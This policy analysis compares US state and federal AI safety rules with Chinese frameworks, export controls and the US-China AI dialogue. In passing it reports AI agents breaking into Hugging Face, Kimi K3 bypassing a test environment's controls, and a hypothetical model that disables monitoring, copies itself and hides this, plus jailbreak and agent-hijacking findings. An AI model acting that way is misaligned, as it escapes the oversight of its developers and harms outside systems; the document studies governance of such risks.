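A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if one is, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally, which rules that apply only at release would not cover.

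Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. They have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model to get round its developer's monitoring also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the duty to report would have depended largely on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

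The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is tiny compared with a training run costing billions, so the law relies more on publicity and on protecting employees who report serious dangers. It sets no maximum level of risk and does not let the state block a release, so a company could comply by adopting and publishing weak safety thresholds.

The compute threshold leaves out some widely used models. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives a training compute of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of California's threshold. SB 53 would not have applied to V3, even though Californians could download it freely.

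### New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than California's SB 53. It would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

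The amended Act uses the same thresholds for compute and revenue, requires a similar published framework, and drops the ban on risky releases. It cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours after a developer determines that one has occurred. The Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish annual reports.

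A company that complies with SB 53 will therefore have already done most of what New York requires. Leading the Future's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weak here, but it would be stronger if other states chose different thresholds or definitions.

### Federal testing

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold came from President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above that size and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order and has not replaced these requirements.

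The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, now tests commercial models. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to their models before and after release.

During this voluntary testing in 2025, CAISI's staff found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

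CAISI can also test Chinese open-weight models without the developers' help. In September 2025 it reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry, but other researchers could check its result because the DeepSeek model was public. Newer models may behave differently.

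Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI provides for voluntary, classified evaluation of models before release. Government scientists have information about nuclear weapons and hacking that company staff cannot legally see, so they can ask a model harder questions and recognise a dangerous answer. But the public cannot see the results, and a developer that expects a bad result can decline.

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would turn some of this into law by combining compulsory disclosure with audits. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an outside audit. An auditor could check whether a company follows its published framework, which outsiders can now only guess from leaks and incidents. The value of the audits would depend largely on whether auditors could examine unreleased models, who chose and paid them, and what happened after a bad report. If the audits were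 superficial, a law that also preempted SB 53 and the RAISE Act could leave the United States with weaker rules than it has now.

### China's safety frameworks

The fullest Chinese account of severe AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 by TC260, the standards committee behind the chatbot tests. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first version raised the possibility that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with people for control. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website later linked this principle to human survival.

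The framework also covers misuse. The first version warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to produce nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data. TC260 issued version 3.0 in September 2026, shortly before Xi met Trump, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI. Earlier that month, the newsletter reported that the regulator was drawing attention to loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

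These concerns look much like California's, but the framework creates no legal duties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called version 2.0 a useful guide to how Chinese policymakers think and a possible preview of technical standards and even regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that the internet regulator, the CAC, has not hurried to add binding rules since its rules on generative AI, and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

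In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They call for developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A duty to "improve" has no measurable minimum, so a regulator would struggle to show that a company had failed to meet it.

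### How Chinese guidance can become binding

The Chinese government can make a standard mandatory, as it did with content labels. Regulators can give a recommended standard force by using it to decide whether a product may launch, as they did with the 2024 chatbot tests. The document containing those tests also told companies to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for models that help users write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But its pass marks covered only a separate list of 31 risks.

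China is developing standards on frontier risks, but slowly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that technical standards plans from early 2025 included such risks. In March 2026, TC260 created a working group for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting, AI Safety in China reported. The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more immediate: grading the risks of AI applications, companion chatbots, agents, guardrails and data protection. In May, the group discussed 16 proposed national standards with more than 350 people from over 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

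The revised Cybersecurity Law has had less effect on developers than its rank as a national law might suggest. The amendments took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. Their clause on AI commits the government to support research, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring, but gives developers no specific duty to test a model or report a danger.

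China has strict reporting rules for cybersecurity incidents. Most network operators must report a serious incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one, which is far quicker than either American state requires. The rules cover events such as large data leaks and network failures. They would apply to an AI agent that broke into a company's systems, but probably not to a model that deceived its developer without causing a breach. AI Safety in China has also described a voluntary Chinese guide to grading and responding to AI incidents, which is closer to what SB 53 covers.

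A general AI law could fill the gap. AI Safety in China reports that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences are preparing a fourth version of their model law. The new version would have developers of foundation models monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" and take measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control. A second group, at the China University of Political Science and Law, has called for emergency procedures and accountability for such risks. Neither group can legislate, but the Straits Times reports that Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. The timing and contents of any such law remain open.

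### State benchmarks and company promises

In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark. It adds tests for deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. But according to AI Safety in China, CAICT's first results of 2026 dealt with agents on phones and other devices, and the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. CAICT has also kept its published results anonymous, so customers cannot tell which developers did badly.

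The industry ministry began work on another benchmark in July. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Weapons and loss of control are not among these headings. The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's chatbot document, which suggests that its designers started from the existing product rules.

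One reason for this order of priorities may be that Chinese experts think the worst outcomes are a long way off. According to AI Safety in China, a state-affiliated think tank accepted in a comprehensive report that artificial general intelligence could bring a loss of control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. The think tank took cyberattacks more seriously. It tested coding models and found most lacked adequate safeguards against criminal use.

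Companies have made promises of their own. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments to test their models for dangers, set up safety teams and be more open. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found that these had much in common with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul signatories went further by promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was among the few Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments.

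In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with similar thresholds, called "red lines", for dangers such as biological weapons and self-replication. Thirteen Chinese companies signed further commitments on agents in February 2026. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in the summer or early autumn of 2026, and ByteDance has set up a new safety department, according to AI Safety in China.

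American companies also began with voluntary promises, but SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. No Chinese law penalizes a company for breaking its commitments, though the company would risk its reputation and perhaps the regulator's goodwill. The Straits Times reports that outside safety assessments are also optional in China.

### China's draft export controls

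China's most concrete rules for frontier models cover exports. CSET's *China Export Control Catalog July 2025* explains that China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export and a longer list that they may export only with restrictions. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, invited comments until 15 November.

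China's proposed additions to its export controls cover models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Companies could not export technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would need a licence to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) emphasises that the proposal would define the restrictions more clearly for Chinese companies expanding abroad. The thresholds for models reportedly include 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and two trillion parameters.

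Those two thresholds can cover different models. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute threshold, yet the model reaches the parameter threshold. A test based on size could therefore cover Chinese models that get good results from scarce chips but fall below California's compute threshold. It could also cover large models that are not especially capable.

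The exemptions are broad. The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that the rules would cover a restricted model installed on computers abroad, with near-automatic licences for lower-risk cases such as a company's own overseas cloud. They would not cover foreign customers who use the model over the internet through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports the API exemption. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and companies would get automatic licences to publish restricted technology as open source.

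The ministry gave safety as one of its reasons. In a published interview, its spokesperson said that attackers could use such technology against critical systems, that it might endanger national and global security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. The exemptions don't serve that purpose well, because a foreign criminal could still send requests to a restricted model through its API, and anyone could download one after an open release. The controls would do more to stop a rival company from acquiring a model or the technology behind it than to prevent misuse. They also place no limits on what a developer builds or sells within China.

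One part is already binding. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before transferring or licensing the listed technologies abroad, a requirement that lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. Chinese officials will therefore learn something about where the most advanced technology goes, even when they do not restrict its export.

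The United States briefly had a similar policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, but exempting open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Both governments thus used the same compute threshold to identify sensitive models, and neither was willing to obstruct open release.

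The main rules compare as follows:

| | California and New York | US federal testing | China's frameworks and benchmarks | China's draft export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Advanced models, by agreement | AI in general | Reportedly 10²⁶ FLOP and two trillion parameters, among other tests |
| **Testing** | The developer assesses its own models | CAISI and other agencies test if the company agrees | State bodies test for some severe risks | None |
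| **Publication** | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | No duty | No duty; CAICT's results are anonymous | No duty; exporters register with the ministry |
| **Incident reports** | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger. New York: 72 hours | No duty | Guidance, plus binding rules for cybersecurity incidents | None |
| **Open weights** | Same duties as for closed models | CAISI can test them freely | Guidance on their risks | Public technology exempt; automatic licences for new releases |
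| **Penalties** | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | None | None | Penalties under trade law |
| **Status** | Binding, in New York from January 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Draft, but registration is binding |

### Agreement in wording and in obligation

*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Saad Siddiqui, Lujain Ibrahim, Kristy Loke and colleagues, is the most systematic comparison of Chinese and American documents. They analysed more than 40 government policies and corporate documents in the original languages. They coded these using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, then looked for overlap between the two countries in the risks discussed and the responses proposed.

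They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about algorithmic transparency and the reliability of AI systems, and support for involving many kinds of organisation in governance. They recommended these areas as topics for talks between the two countries. Working in both languages was a strength, because translators often choose familiar English terms that make Chinese policy look more like American policy than it is.

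A study of this kind can show that officials and companies in both countries recognise the same problem, but not that they have accepted the same duty. For example, SB 53 requires a company to publish its safety framework, while Chinese developers mostly disclose information to regulators. A researcher could code documents from both countries under transparency, even though a Chinese citizen would learn much less than a Californian. The study also appeared before version 2.0 of the Chinese framework and before SB 53 became law, so the overlap on severe risks may now be larger.

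A company might discover that a model it uses internally has switched off its monitoring software, copied itself to another of the company's servers and concealed what it did, without hurting anyone. In California, the company would probably have to report this within 15 days if the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. From January, a large developer covered by New York's law would have 72 hours. China's AI Safety Governance Framework describes a very similar scenario, but a Chinese company would probably have no legal duty to tell anyone unless the model had also caused a cybersecurity incident.

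The premise that China would not adopt a similar rule is therefore much stronger for severe risks than for consumer products. No Chinese law yet requires frontier developers to do what SB 53 requires. SB 53 still does not threaten the American lead, since publishing plans and reporting incidents probably delays research by only hours or days. The difference between the two countries' laws matters more for stricter proposals, such as long waiting periods, which also have no Chinese equivalent that supporters of regulation could cite.

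### Overlaps that could become baseline rules

Testing whether models can help with cyberattacks and weapons is the most promising overlap between the two countries. American officials worry about attacks on payment systems, and China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger Chinese infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. Both governments also have organisations that could do the testing, CAISI in the US and CAICT in China.

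The two countries would need different legal steps to require tests for dangerous abilities. China could add these abilities to the tests that chatbots must pass before launch, which would probably need a new standard but no new statute. Those tests would still not cover models that a company uses only internally. The United States would need an act of Congress to make federal testing compulsory. Under a baseline rule, each country could run its own tests and keep the most sensitive questions secret, as long as both tested for the same kinds of danger.

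Incident reporting is also a realistic candidate for a common rule, because Chinese companies already report cybersecurity incidents quickly and California has a legal definition of an AI incident. To be useful, a common definition would need to be wider than California's. It should include cases where a model escapes its controls but harms nobody, so that other developers can learn from the failure before a similar one causes a disaster. Companies might accept this wider duty more readily if their early reports to the regulator were confidential.

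Companies that have already signed voluntary commitments would have little more to do if the law required them to write a safety plan and follow it. China would need to give those commitments legal force, while the United States could extend SB 53's approach to the whole country. The rule would have to specify what a plan must cover, since otherwise a company could satisfy it with a page of general promises.

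Loss of control is harder to turn into a common rule, even though the Chinese framework and SB 53 describe it in similar terms. Researchers have fewer agreed tests for it than for hacking, and a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. The two countries could start by requiring developers to look for warning signs, such as attempts by a model to copy itself or disable monitoring. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so developers in both countries now have practical experience of the problem.

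The two countries' existing rules offer the least to build on for open-weight models. Neither country stops developers from publishing very capable ones, and Chinese policy encourages open release, though some Chinese scholars see a need for limits. In a paper summarised by AI Safety in China, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University say they think open models need no urgent regulation now, but that a jump in ability could change this quickly. They propose a permanent centre to assess such models and classify them by capability and likely spread. A common rule could require tests before publication, while the developer can still decide to keep the weights private.

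## What China says it wants and what it has agreed with the United States

Testing AI for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents can become baseline international requirements only if China wants them or will accept them in return for something else. China has published several proposals on AI since 2023 and has agreed to a handful of joint statements with the United States. The proposals promote both safety and China's commercial and diplomatic interests, and none of the joint statements requires anything of developers.

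### China's proposals

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It is a short list of principles, a few of which would work as baseline rules if governments gave them legal force. Under these, countries would test AI systems and manage them according to risk. Developers would keep their systems under human control and build them so that others could review, monitor and trace them. Governments would work together to keep terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and major powers would take particular care over its military use.

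Much of the initiative serves other purposes. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back AI in other countries, and disrupting the supply chain through monopolies and coercion. These objections were probably aimed at the United States, which had tightened its chip controls the day before. The initiative would require companies that sell AI abroad to obey local law, which in China includes the censorship rules. It also seeks more influence for developing countries and supports talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

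China released a more practical document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It proposes testing for risks, sharing information about threats, preparing for emergencies, and making AI services traceable so that misuse is easier to detect. The incident channel that China and the United States agreed in 2026 is a narrow version of the proposals on threats and emergencies. Safety is only one of the plan's 13 headings. Others cover data centres, electricity, open-source software, training data, technical standards and help for poorer countries.

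Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference. Xi promoted a global body at that year's Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea, according to Stan (2026), in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*. China launched the organisation in July 2026, the same month Xi addressed the next conference in Shanghai. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, counts 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. The organisation might write safety standards, but it could not impose them on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

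China's support for open models helps it gain influence abroad, but it can also help people defend themselves. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his staff tried to use closed American models against OpenAI agents that had broken into his company's systems. He said the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff fought off the attack with an open Chinese model. A common rule against open release would take that option away from defenders as well as attackers.

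At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each play to their strengths and not guard against one another, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump", 2026). He also said they could continue their AI dialogue, should jointly prevent misuse and should keep the technology under human control. Preventing misuse could lead to common tests or incident reports. The remark about guarding probably refers to American restrictions, since Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests that week.

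Beijing has continued to object to exclusive groups. On 16 November a reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. Mao replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* ("Foreign ministry: the two sides are in contact about the leaders' meeting", 2026).

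The United States can take up the proposals on testing and human control while refusing those on chips, as long as China does not make one depend on the other. So far China has not linked them. The September talks excluded chip controls, but China still agreed to the incident channel. The United States tightened chip controls again three days before the November meeting in Shenzhen, but Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety.

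### From Bletchley to Lima

The two countries first endorsed a common text on severe AI risks in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The declaration acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. It gives developers a strong responsibility to test their models but sets no specific test or deadline. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that included the United States but not China agreed with leading companies to cooperate on testing models before release.

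In 2024 the United States and China each backed the other's non-binding resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. The American resolution, in March, was about safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, in July, was about help for developing countries.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. With no agreed agenda beyond an exchange of views, each side repeated existing complaints, the Americans about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

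Biden and Xi reached a much more precise understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was easy to agree to, because American policy already required human control and a Chinese leader has little reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. The commitment also doesn't cover anything that happens before the decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to a reported attack might simply accept the conclusion of an AI warning system. Still, the same promise appears in both governments' published accounts, which is not true of later statements on military AI.

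### The September agreement

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Officials got further on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan.

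Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel, well short of a treaty. It cites an earlier Nikkei report that the Americans also wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information. The September texts do not include the request to laboratories.

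China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, but they had already held talks in Geneva. The meeting was the first under Trump, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as part of consultations on trade and the economy. This gave AI the attention of two officials close to their presidents, but neither delegation's leaders specialised in the technology.

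On the morning of the White House talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of a shared responsibility to manage AI for good, Roytburg reports. Xi was asking for more cooperation than Trump's post implied, but he proposed no specific new rule and so did not directly contradict Trump.

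The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passage from each.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
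| **State of the dialogue** | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed on its "establishment" |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Definition of an incident** | None | None |

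The two passages match closely enough to show a real agreement, but it commits the two countries only to talk and to set up a line for warnings. The passages differ mainly in terminology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese government's text, published a day later, did not use it. Xinhua's Chinese account of the November meeting used it only when reporting what Trump said, and had Xi speak of "artificial intelligence". The choice of term hardly matters in itself, but China's own documents do not confirm that China agreed to it, as the White House announced. That is a reason for care with other American accounts of what Xi accepted.

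The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw such arrangements as an attempt to make the relationship depend less on the two leaders' personal rapport. That would matter for AI because one government may need to alert the other when the leaders are not on good terms.

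Washington and Beijing disagree about where the dialogue should lead. On 28 September China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China was willing to continue it but that the UN should have the central role in governing AI (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ*, "China to keep communicating with the US through the AI dialogue", 2026). The White House's Michael Kratsios had just ruled out any move towards global governance, and the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, as Stan reported. A rule that only the two countries applied would avoid this dispute, because neither would have to accept an international regulator.

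### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. American officials have since described two agreements on AI, and neither appears in China's account.

Trump mentioned "minimum guardrails" but did not define them. His remark expresses a shared attitude but contains no rule that a company could follow or break.

The other comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

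These versions would permit very different things. Suppose a general sends a swarm of drones to attack an air base, and the drones choose their own targets. A human has launched the operation, so the attack satisfies Bessent's second version. Whether it satisfies the first depends on whether "involved" means approving each target, watching the drones with the power to call them off, or only giving the order. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

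Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump", 2026) gives China's account. In it, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. In the text, the two sides agree only to an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", Beijing's phrase as given in English in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

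Bessent may well be right that Xi accepted the principle, since Xi's call for human control is compatible with what Bessent described, and a summary of an hour's conversation leaves a lot out. But China has publicly expressed only a general hope that people will control AI, which is much weaker than a promise about military operations. Both governments published the nuclear commitment in Lima, which shows that Beijing will put such a promise in writing when it wants to.

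### The round due in November

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the first session would be and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning suggested asking the relevant department, without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the US–China AI dialogue hold its first meeting?", 2026).

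On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, The Straits Times reported. He had predicted an exchange of testing methods, but neither Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting nor Reuters' report of his interview the day after the meeting mentions it.

China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would soon meet (Michelle Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A full session of the AI dialogue would probably have produced a similar announcement. Officials may instead have held a quiet working meeting, or decided that the leaders' conversation was enough to meet the deadline. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides might want to begin with farm trade because it was easier to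 advance than AI or chips.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint statement there on military decisions, or a date and participants for the dialogue, would remove much of the doubt.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The published September texts commit the two countries to setting up an AI channel but omit nearly everything officials would need to use it, including who will answer a message, which events require one, and what the sender must do afterwards. By contrast, the annex to the June 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union specified the cable route, a back-up radio circuit, the machines at each end and the languages.

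The two governments may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. Bessent's proposal covered threats to national security, which each government would judge for itself. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese regulators apply it to political content as well as to accidents. A convincing deepfake of a Chinese leader might count as an incident in Beijing but not in Washington.

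Public health has a tested way of dealing with this problem. Under the International Health Regulations, a government that detects an unusual outbreak asks whether the effects are serious, whether the event is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. An AI version could ask these questions:

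- Could the incident cause deaths or major damage?
- Is it still going on?
- Could it reach the other country?
- Might the other country mistake it for a deliberate attack?

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did no known physical harm, and American officials might not have treated it as a national security event. But the agents were active on systems outside OpenAI's control, and Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face. A rule that required a warning after two positive answers would therefore have covered the break-in. Such a low threshold would also produce more false alarms, and officials who receive too many may stop reading the warnings carefully.

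The US government cannot warn China about an AI incident that a company has kept secret, and neither country has a national law that requires developers to report AI incidents as such. California's emergency office may pass the reports it receives to the federal government, but it doesn't have to. The channel would work much better if both countries first adopted domestic reporting rules.

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes its control and begins attacking Chinese banks. If the United States told China only this, Beijing might conclude that the attack was deliberate and the warning a cover story. Chinese engineers would need to know how to recognise the agent, how to block it and whether the company had shut it down. The Americans might hesitate to share these details, which could reveal a software flaw that Chinese hackers could exploit before anyone repaired it. One solution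 would be to require a short factual warning within an hour or so, and technical details once a repair is ready.

The two governments could put several pairs of agencies in charge:

| American side | Chinese side | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng's office | They negotiated the agreement and can reach their leaders quickly | Their staff work mainly on trade and finance |
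| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | CNCERT, the national cyber emergency team | They respond to attacks at any hour | They deal with networks more than with the behaviour of models |
| CAISI | CAICT or another state testing body | Their staff know how to test models | They run no emergency service and cannot order a company to act |
| State Department's risk reduction centre | Foreign ministry | The American centre has exchanged notices with Moscow since 1988 | Diplomats would have to send technical questions elsewhere |

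The cyber emergency teams look like the best choice because they already work around the clock, and software agents can spread in minutes. The testing bodies could be on call to interpret what a model has done, and Treasury officials could still handle the politics. But intelligence agencies take a close interest in cyberattacks, so each side might suspect the other of using the channel to gather information.

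China has also refused or suspended talks when relations were bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Operators of the Cold War hotline sent each other test messages every hour, which kept the line working and made its use routine. A line that technical teams test every day would probably survive a quarrel better than one that only ministers use.

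The day before the White House talks, Dario Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council that countries start with small agreements any country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then find ways to verify them, and only then build a global alert system. Trump and Xi have instead begun with alerts. Alerts require little trust, since a country can receive a warning without believing the sender's other promises, but they do not prevent the incident being reported.

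### Judging Beijing by what its promises cost

Chinese leaders often say that people must control AI, but a government can easily say this without meaning it. Actions are better evidence if an insincere government would avoid them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that a government is serious about severe AI risks. If 90% of serious governments and 80% of others would sign a vague statement, a signature raises the estimate only to 53%. If 40% of serious governments but only 10% of others would pass a law that slowed their own developers, passing one raises it to 80%. A long list of joint statements can therefore add little evidence that a government is serious.

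China's rules on AI products burden its developers, for example by making them wait to launch a chatbot. But much of this regulation protects the Communist Party's control over speech, which the party would want regardless of its views on AI accidents. On severe risks, where a strict rule might slow the leading laboratories, China has so far issued mostly guidance.

China's treatment of its own companies supports the same conclusion. The regulator applies its consumer-product rules to Chinese and foreign companies alike, and has punished even ByteDance. There is little comparable evidence for frontier models, because Beijing has not publicly held back a leading Chinese model over a severe risk. Delaying a DeepSeek release until the company had fixed a dangerous fault would be strong evidence of Beijing's sincerity.

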